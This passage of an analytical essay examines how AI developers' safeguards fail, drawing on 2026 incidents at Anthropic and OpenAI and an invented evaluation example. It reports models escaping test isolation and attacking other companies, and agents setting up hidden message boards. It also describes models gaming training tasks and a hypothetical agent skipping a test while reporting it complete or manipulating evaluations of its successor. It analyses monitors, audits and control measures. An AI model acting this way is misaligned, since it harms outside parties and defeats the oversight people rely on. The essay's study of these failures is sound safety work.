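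The case meets three of the four tests for drift reasonably well. More than one organization relied on the isolation, and the prompts stated it in writing, although Anthropic has not published its agreement with Irregular. The arrangement appeared to work for months without raising alarm. Anthropic kept running models without their usual safeguards because it believed the environment was closed. The case fails the second test because nothing suggests that the environments were once sealed and then gradually opened. A configuration error present from the start is not drift, and neither was the Black Hawk crews' outdated identification code.

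Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that engineers had no established check on sandboxes to drift away from. Such drift could have explained why nobody found the wrong setting, even if it had been there from the first day. For example, engineers might have once tested every sandbox, later tested only new ones, and eventually stopped. But the company admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, and that it needed a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed. Its wider work on monitoring had also missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

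Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. A single inspection would have found this error, but repeated inspections can also detect a sandbox that has lost its isolation since the last check. Testers must also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. That way, the limit still applies if the isolation fails, and the model isn't given a false claim that may make real systems look like part of the exercise.

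In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It later withdrew part of that explanation. In their reasoning, the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The organizational failure was therefore necessary for the harm but does not fully explain it. Since the company's first account of its models proved too simple, its short account of the misunderstanding may also need correcting. METR has agreed to investigate, with access to Anthropic's employees and records.

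The UK AI Security Institute reported a superficially similar incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so nobody was relying on isolation that did not exist.

### OpenAI's signals before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI built and ran its own test environment. *What went wrong*, a CNN article by Gold published two days after the disclosure, cites Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who pointed out that the sandbox was never completely cut off. OpenAI allowed its agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) to install programs through an internal service that could reach the internet. The designers knew about this route and had judged it acceptable, so it was neither a configuration error nor a departure from the plan. Their judgment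 proved wrong because the service had flaws that neither OpenAI nor its supplier knew about.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's handling of the case, so the main evidence on the organizational questions is OpenAI's own account.

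The dates in OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, show that staff had noticed parts of the problem well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did or did not do |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders of the July response |
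| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the message board and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the software service | OpenAI shut down the service, fixed known weaknesses and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff learned that Hugging Face had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
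| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence connecting OpenAI's agents with the break-in | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They treated the outage as a security problem in one piece of software. Rebuilding that software incidentally erased the message board. By 8 July, the day after tests resumed, agents had set up another message board and were reaching the internet again.

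At least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board before 5 July, but the information did not reach the people who needed it, just as the Black Hawks' schedule reached one office in Turkey but not another. OpenAI writes that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. An engineer knows to tell the security team about a stolen password, but it may have been less obvious whom to tell about agents leaving each other notes.

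The decision of 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked that day. The test was meant to measure whether a model could break into software, so the responders would have expected some aggressive activity and may have thought they were watching a successful test. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

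The case passes the first test for drift, since several teams relied on the rule that these agents had no internet access. It also passes the fourth, since tests resumed on 7 July although people elsewhere in the company had already seen the isolation fail. But it clearly fails the third, because there were repeated alarms. It also fails the second, because the agents broke the isolation rule and there is no evidence that staff had slowly stopped enforcing it. Staff responded more strongly on 5 July than on 27 June.

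On-call staff in June seem to have had little written guidance on when to stop a test, and so little to drift from. OpenAI had an incident response plan, but it began adding specific triggers for reporting misbehavior by models and a clear statement of who could pause a test only after the attack.

OpenAI had responded firmly to an earlier warning sign. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was supposed to keep its test results private but got onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, improved its safeguards and later brought it back. It disclosed this on 20 July, at least 10 weeks after the model had posted the results. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew that a model had reached the internet against instructions, but it isn't known whether those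 running the cybersecurity tests heard about it in time to change anything.

### Warnings about monitoring

The New York Times report describes a different kind of failure. Months before the attack, two employees emailed senior executives to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols.

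OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety, took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said OpenAI recognized "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. As the newspaper reports it, he did not dispute that the emails existed.

Reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than recollection alone. However, the employees are anonymous, and the New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. The article's evidence shows that executives answered the two employees with a reason, so "overruled" is more accurate than "ignored", the word used in its opening.

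OpenAI's technical report partly supports the employees. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that it had historically monitored models' reasoning mainly in internal coding work rather than in research. The company estimates that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Better monitoring of tests might therefore have prevented the worst of the attack. The article does not quote the emails in full, so it is unclear whether the employees foresaw an attack on another company or had a more general worry.

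Executives at a large company presumably receive many warnings, most of which may not be followed by any harm. Dekker's objection to searching for broken rules after an accident also applies to searching for overlooked emails. A fair judge would want to know what other warnings the executives received that spring and what they did about them.

If the account is accurate, it is evidence against practical drift, because employees saw a gap and explained it to people with the authority to close it. Showing executives the gap again might not have changed their decision, any more than another request for indicator lights would have persuaded the managers of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. A better remedy would be to let someone who is not responsible for the release date decide whether a test may continue.

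### Records that distinguish the explanations

These failures look alike from outside because in each one a model that should have been isolated reached another company. Investigators need different records to distinguish the causes.

| Explanation | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Was the environment ever sealed? | Settings and network logs from the first run |
| Practical drift | Did people once make a check and then gradually stop? | Dated records of the check over many months |
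| Overruled warning | Did someone with authority hear about the gap and decide to continue? | The warning and the reply |
| Normalization of deviance | Did staff keep seeing the same sign and come to accept it? | Incident notes that explain the sign away more than once |

One case can have several causes. For example, a manager might overrule a warning about monitoring while an unnoticed configuration error leaves a sandbox open. If investigators stop at the error, they will correct the setting and leave the monitoring decision in place.

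OpenAI's new rules would make it possible to look for drift. When a serious alert reaches the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Each false alarm will make pausing seem more like a waste of time, so staff may begin to assume that alerts resembling earlier false alarms are also false. The time and outcome of every alert would show whether this was happening. Anthropic has already had a similar problem with the exercises it uses to train models. Automated monitors flagged faulty exercises, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

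### Barkett and colleagues on normalization of deviance

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are prone to the organizational failures that led to the loss of Challenger. They also examine the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. From these cases and earlier research they take four mechanisms:

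- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until those who want to wait have to prove that there is a danger.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy, a term from Vaughan, means that the division of labor and the chain of command keep information from people who could act on it.
- Erosion of independent oversight occurs as regulators become collaborators of the companies they are supposed to check.

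Barkett and colleagues find all four at AI developers. They think the danger is greater there than it was at NASA or Boeing, because the companies are young and nobody fully understands their systems. They also argue that a developer can complete every required evaluation and still move toward disaster, since the people who interpret the results are under the same pressures as everyone else. This differs from Snook's argument, which depends on one unit departing from a written rule.

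The paper mentions the Hugging Face attack only briefly, in its discussion of false assurance. The attack is a poor example of that mechanism, since the published accounts do not show that OpenAI relaxed its isolation because earlier tests had been safe. Structural secrecy much better describes what happened on 5 July, when the people in charge of the response did not know what colleagues had seen in May and June.

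The decision of 27 June comes closest to normalization of deviance. Staff saw a warning sign, traced it to a test and let the test continue. But one decision does not establish a norm. The case for calling it normalization would be stronger if OpenAI's records showed several on-call teams accepting the same kind of activity until nobody thought it worth reporting.

If the employees' account is right, the emails to executives show production pressure. But Barkett and colleagues distinguish normalization, in which people sincerely believe they are acting safely, from the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly weigh safety against its cost. An executive who answers a warning by citing a release date seems to fit the second model better, although the executives may also have believed that the existing monitoring was good enough.

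Before the 2026 incidents came to light, Anthropic had described milder forms of the same two problems, biased reasoning and reckless pursuit of a task, in the safety reports that accompany its models. It knew about these problems and released the models anyway. The company now says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. This resembles the erosion of the space shuttle's seals, which NASA's engineers had also documented. The open connection in Irregular's tests does not fit this pattern, because nobody saw a sign that they could have explained away.

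But Anthropic did act on some of these signs, which suggests that its staff had not simply come to accept them as normal. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was learning to game its tasks. In April, when new training exercises were arriving faster than staff could check them, it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises as faulty.

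Erosion of oversight is the hardest mechanism to apply, because supervision of AI tests was weak from the beginning, whereas Boeing's regulator lost some of the independence it once had. Under California's SB 53, large developers report privately to the state on the risks of using their models internally, and the law sets no minimum standard for their safeguards. Transformer adds that OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report the Hugging Face attack.

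The whole argument faces a similar difficulty, because deviance can become normal only where a norm already exists. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that in a new industry, common practice often becomes the standard. Isolation is one of the clearer exceptions, since everyone involved agreed that a test described as offline should be offline.

Barkett and colleagues call their contribution conceptual and write that "consistency is not proof", because the same events could also occur in organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they suggest looking at what prompts developers to revise their safety policies. Revisions should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, and moves by competitors if deviance is becoming normal. The restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced after July followed safety failures, which counts as learning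 on this measure, but almost any company would tighten its rules after such publicity. Better evidence would come from the revisions each company makes when there is no such publicity and a competitor has just released a stronger model.

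## One AI safety rule after its authors leave: a worked example and the checks that could catch the change

David Robinson says he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of the company's most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. News of his departure came out on 2 October 2026. A report that day said he had left the previous week, but Robinson wrote in an essay for *The Atlantic* that he had resigned "this week". OpenAI had not named a successor by then.

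David Robinson led only the part of OpenAI's Safety Systems team that explained its technical work to the public, although Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* describes him as the team's leader. Johannes Heidecke ran the whole team until July 2026, when he told staff that he was leaving. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* names Saachi Jain as the interim head and Mia Glaese as the new vice president in charge of research and safety. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Heidecke had taken over from Lilian Weng. The article also describes a memo by the chief research officer, Mark Chen, about shorter release cycles and growing problems in coordinating safety work.

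Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, says Heidecke's exit follows a long series of departures and disbanded teams. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI dissolved the team working out how to safely build AI smarter than humans, and both of its leaders left. That October, it dissolved its AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on the subject, resigned.

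Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, left on 9 February 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* (2026). In his farewell letter, he mentioned writing one of the first AI safety cases, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, according to El Observador's *Jefe de Seguridad de importante empresa de IA renunció a su cargo*. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In 2024, Sam McCandlish handed the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, which oversees how Anthropic carries out its policy, to Jared Kaplan but stayed on as chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools.

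None of these departures is evidence of drift. Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's framework and was still at the company in February 2026, when it said it had only recently noticed an ambiguity in the framework, so his presence did not prevent the confusion. Authors may also want a rule changed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, later argued for replacing its firm commitments with goals. (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in the newsletter thezvi, notes that he was not working at Anthropic when it made those commitments.) News reports about resignations mostly cover jobs and motives, not how colleagues apply the rules afterwards.

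What a departure certainly changes is whom a newcomer can ask.

### A ten-day test on a two-week schedule

This example is invented. An AI company has a rule that nobody may use a stronger model internally until the evaluation team has tested it for ten days. The test takes that long because its most important exercise is breaking into a practice network, and a serious attempt can last several days. Each model gets a score out of 100, which the security team uses to decide what the model may do. A model that scores below 50 may work on the company's code and run programs without approval. One that scores 50 or more must stay in a closed environment, where a person approves each step.

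The woman who wrote the rule leaves a few months later. The written rule includes the ten days and the limit of 50, but not the reason the test takes so long or the fact that the security team uses the score. While she was there, people could ask her.

In the designed stage, the first of the four in Snook's theory, a new version arrives about every 90 days and a ten-day wait seems reasonable. The author could have improved the rule most easily at this stage by adding two sentences, one giving the reason for the ten days and one listing who relies on the score. She knew both without looking anything up, but her successor would have to suspect that something was missing and then interview several people to reconstruct it.

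In the engineered stage, development speeds up and a new version arrives every 14 days. After a ten-day test, engineers can use each version for only four days before the next one replaces it. A two-day test would give them 12 days. The evaluators hear about this every two weeks, and no model has yet scored close to 50.

Then a version arrives that mostly fixes faults, and the team has to decide whether it counts as "stronger". The author might have ruled that a two-day test was enough for this version but insisted on a full test soon afterwards, because she knew that small improvements add up. Without her, the decision falls to the evaluators, who would have to do the extra eight days of work that a full test would require.

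The applied stage begins with that one exception. The next exceptions are for versions that engineers describe as only slightly better, and after a few months every version gets the two-day test. It uses short exercises and raises an alarm only if a version scores more than 5 points above the one before. Suppose the last version to get the full test scored 35, and each later version would gain 3 points on either test. After n versions, the full score would be:

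35 + 3n

The score reaches 50 with the fifth version, only ten weeks after the last full test. The two-day test does not flag the rise, because no single version has gained more than 3 points.

The evaluators still send the security team the same form, which has one line for the result. They used to enter the score from the ten-day test, but now they write "below 50", which they believe is true. The security team gets a completed form for every version and gives each version wide access.

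At this stage the author could have told the evaluators that the security team reads that line. A short message to the security team would have made the shortcut an open change to the rule, and the team could have kept each version in the closed environment unless it had passed the full test. The engineers might have preferred this, since they would have had each version for 12 days with restrictions instead of four days without them.

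For a while nothing goes wrong, because engineers watch the model as it works and stop it when it makes a mistake. The failed stage comes when a research group asks to leave the model running unattended over a long weekend, on a machine connected to the company's network. The security team checks the form and approves the request, although it now depends completely on a ten-day result that doesn't exist. The author might have recognized this as the situation she had in mind when she wrote the rule. But she could have helped only if someone had told her about the request, and people don't usually show a weekend access request to the person who wrote a testing rule.

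The example was designed to meet all four tests for drift, so it can't show how often drift happens. The pressure in it is realistic, though, since similar pressure led Anthropic to lengthen its three-month testing interval. But Anthropic changed its written rule, which the invented team never did.

Keeping the author might not have been enough either, since the rule at Percy faded while its author was still running the ward. Most of what the author in the invented example knew would fit on half a page, which the company could have kept after she left. It could also have given a permanent post the authority she had over exceptions. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret and apply the policy, and that post continued when Kaplan replaced McCandlish. An officer still needs to know the reasons for a rule, since the expert at Tokaimura had the authority to answer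 the crew's question and still approved the wide tank.

### When AI agents run the test

Suppose the company now has AI agents run the evaluation and fill in the form. Anthropic writes that once models can automate AI research, they might also do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments.

Some of the usual causes of drift would become weaker, because an agent has no free time to protect and doesn't pick up bad habits from senior colleagues. To shorten the test from ten days to two, someone would normally have to edit the agent's instructions, and the file's history would show who did it and when. An investigator could then check whether practice left the rule by steps (the second test for drift) much more easily than at Bedford, where nobody knows how the pilots' habit formed.

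The pressure to shorten the test would remain, because people still decide how long engineers have to wait. The change would also spread faster. When human evaluators adopt a shortcut, a few usually keep doing the full test for a while, and a colleague may notice the difference and ask about it. A single edit to an agent's instructions changes every later test at once, so there is no such difference to notice.

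Agents might also depart from the procedure even if no one edits it. An agent told to finish by Friday may skip a ten-day exercise and report that the evaluation is complete. Anthropic has already seen a model learn to game its training tasks, so this is a reasonable worry. The company may also replace the agent every two weeks, which is faster turnover than the AWACS crews had, and each new agent would learn the job partly from earlier agents' notes. If the notes describe the two-day test as the normal one, the new agent will probably run it. These predictions are based on how drift works among people, and agents may behave differently.

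A more serious problem, with no close human equivalent, is that an agent may be testing its own successor. Anthropic warns that AI systems used widely inside a developer could manipulate the training of later systems and the evidence about whether they are safe. It recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of this work. Deliberate manipulation wouldn't be drift, but it could leave the same trace as an innocent shortcut, a form completed without the long exercise.

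Automation also makes one good remedy easy to implement. The evaluation software could attach the test's name and length to every score, and the access software could block wide access to any model without a ten-day result. This would help the security team in the way the indicator lights helped ferry captains. Someone could still change the setting, but if the security team controlled it, that person would have to ask the security team, which relies on the result.

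### What each check could notice

Outsiders have, or will soon have, several ways to check on an AI developer. Some of these checks cover documents and others cover results or daily practice, and what a check covers determines when outsiders could notice the change.

| Stage | What there is to notice | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | The rule gives no reason and doesn't say who uses the score | A critical reader of the rule |
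| Engineered | Evaluators ask for exceptions or fall behind | Someone who talks to the evaluators |
| Applied | The security team gets results from two-day tests | Someone who compares forms with test logs |
| Failed | The model can do more than its access level assumes | Someone who repeats the full test |

Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports from its own test results. It publishes one every three to six months, which at the invented company would mean one for every six to 13 versions. Each report has to cover noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's safeguards changed or deviated from what the previous report described, even temporarily. This requirement is aimed at something very close to drift, but the drafters have to know about a change and consider it worth mentioning. In the applied stage, the evaluators think the two-day test is normal and the security team has never heard of it.

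The report's readers may catch more errors than its drafters. Anthropic has to give the full text to at least 200 employees, and a version with few redactions to all staff with regular clearance. An evaluator who read that every model gets a ten-day test would know this was false. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, without going through the officer who runs the policy. This check works only if evaluators read the report closely and see the error as a problem rather than slightly outdated wording.

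Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analyzed. This requirement would not help the invented company, because it would be relying on the two-day test to learn that a model had become more dangerous.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review doesn't cover outcomes, so reviewers mainly inspect records. If the ten-day rule counted as a main commitment, a reviewer who asked for the start and end dates of the last ten evaluations would find the shortcut in minutes. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives two examples of procedural commitments in the original policy, appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and updating the policy regularly, and the invented company could do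 both and still run the wrong test.

Outside experts may also review the Risk Reports. They must have no financial ties to Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. Anthropic is committed to such a review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out information important for judging the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic admits that no well-established organizations exist for this kind of work. These reviewers would judge whether the report's argument is sound, so they could miss a fact that is out of date.

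Embedded evaluators could observe daily practice more closely. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said that OpenAI was also ready to admit independent evaluators.

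How much evaluators would notice depends on their access. If they get only finished results, they would see "below 50" on the form, as the security team does. If they can sit with the evaluation team, they could hear the complaints in the engineered stage, before the first exception becomes a habit. If they can also talk to the security team, they could ask what it thinks the form means. The answer would show whether another unit still acts on the written rule, which is the fourth test for drift and can't be determined from documents or scores.

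Staff would have to speak freely. Airlines get pilots to accept observers in Line Operations Safety Audits by promising not to punish anyone for what the observers see. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organization. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees might now hesitate to tell an outsider about a shortcut unless clear rules protect them. An evaluator who stays too long could also come to see the two-day test as normal, so it would be better to rotate evaluators between the companies.

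On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to "self-police" AI development, in the words of Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. An auditor could check a control in two ways. The easier way is to confirm that the company has a rule about testing and that someone is responsible for it. The invented company would pass this check at every stage. The auditor could instead pick one decision, such as the weekend request, and trace it back to the form, the score and the log of the test. This would show what the company did in practice, and it would expose the two-day test even if nobody there thought anything was wrong.

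The same distinction applies to Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028, but their timing is also a problem. At one version every two weeks, 26 versions pass between audits. If the practice changed at a random point in the year, an auditor who was certain to spot the change would do so after an average of six months, or 13 versions. In the example, the model reached the limit after five versions. An annual audit is therefore better suited to checking whether a company can detect its own shortcuts than to catching each one in time.

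An outsider who knew nothing about how the teams work could also catch the change by occasionally running the full ten-day test on a version of the model. The score would show that the model had reached 50, but not why the company had missed it.

Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for problems. Of these measures, this would be the most like the flight recorder at Bedford. The plan mentions security threats, suspicious behavior by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles for its models. A test that ended eight days early would not clearly fit any of these categories, so someone would have to think to look for it.

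### The case against more rules and audits

In passages of his essay that the newsletter thezvi quotes, Robinson argues that critics need to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and consider a company's culture. The newsletter's author agrees that rules fail when people ignore their spirit, because anyone determined to game a rule will find a way. But nobody is gaming a rule in the invented example. The evaluators might have an excellent safety culture and still not know that the security team uses their form.

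Robinson wants AI companies to hire people from other dangerous industries. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience keeping airplanes flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down. Joshua Achiam, who overlapped with him there, calls the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". People with that experience would probably have recognized the two-day test as a familiar kind of mistake, but their industries have not eliminated such mistakes, as the pilots at Bedford and the managers at Tokaimura showed.

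He also wants the layers of redundancy that nuclear plants and airports have. More layers would make the invented company safer at first. But Rasmussen's argument about defence in depth applies here too. Unless the company tested each layer separately, it might not know how many still worked.

Audits can make this worse by giving people another reason not to check. The company that operated the jet at Bedford had passed two voluntary safety audits. If an auditor certified the invented company's testing, the security team would have even less reason to ask what "below 50" meant.

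Audits also take time from the people who run the tests. Suppose the invented company has four evaluators who each work 48 weeks a year, and four outside checks that each take one evaluator six weeks. The checks would use 24 of the team's 192 working weeks, or one-eighth. That could add to the problem, since the evaluators began taking the shortcut because they were short of time. Bisbey's point about overcorrection after accidents also applies, because evaluators may start skipping any new step that seems useless on an ordinary day.

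Another objection is that companies learn more from using their models than from planning every safeguard in advance. Under what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", it releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" calls this approach a massive success, and argues that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned that through iterative deployment. Brundage, who helped spread the idea, now regrets doing so. He accepts that some things can be learned only from experience, but objects to releasing systems with known flaws when this speeds up shipping but not learning. His objection applies to the two-day test, because the evaluators already know that it leaves out the long exercises, and running it 20 times will teach them nothing about how a model would do on those exercises.

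The best argument for outside checks is that without them, nobody outside a company can tell whether it is following its rules. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety. He wants safety frameworks to meet minimum standards and independent organizations to verify that companies keep to them. He was about to join such an organization, so he has an interest in the idea, but he had also worked on safety inside Anthropic. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI answered Robinson's criticisms partly by saying that it was expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators.

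The objections are strong against audits that only read documents and against new rules added to old ones, but much weaker against watching how people work or replacing a rule that nobody can follow with one that they can. The invented company could give every third version the full test and the other two the short one, which would cut testing over three versions from 30 days to 14. A version can gain up to 5 points without setting off the short test's alarm, so two in a row could gain 10 points unnoticed. The security team would therefore give wide access only if the last full score was below 40, and would restrict any version that set off the alarm until it had passed a full test. This would be safe only if gains on the short exercises matched gains on the long ones, which the evaluators could check when they ran the full test every six weeks.
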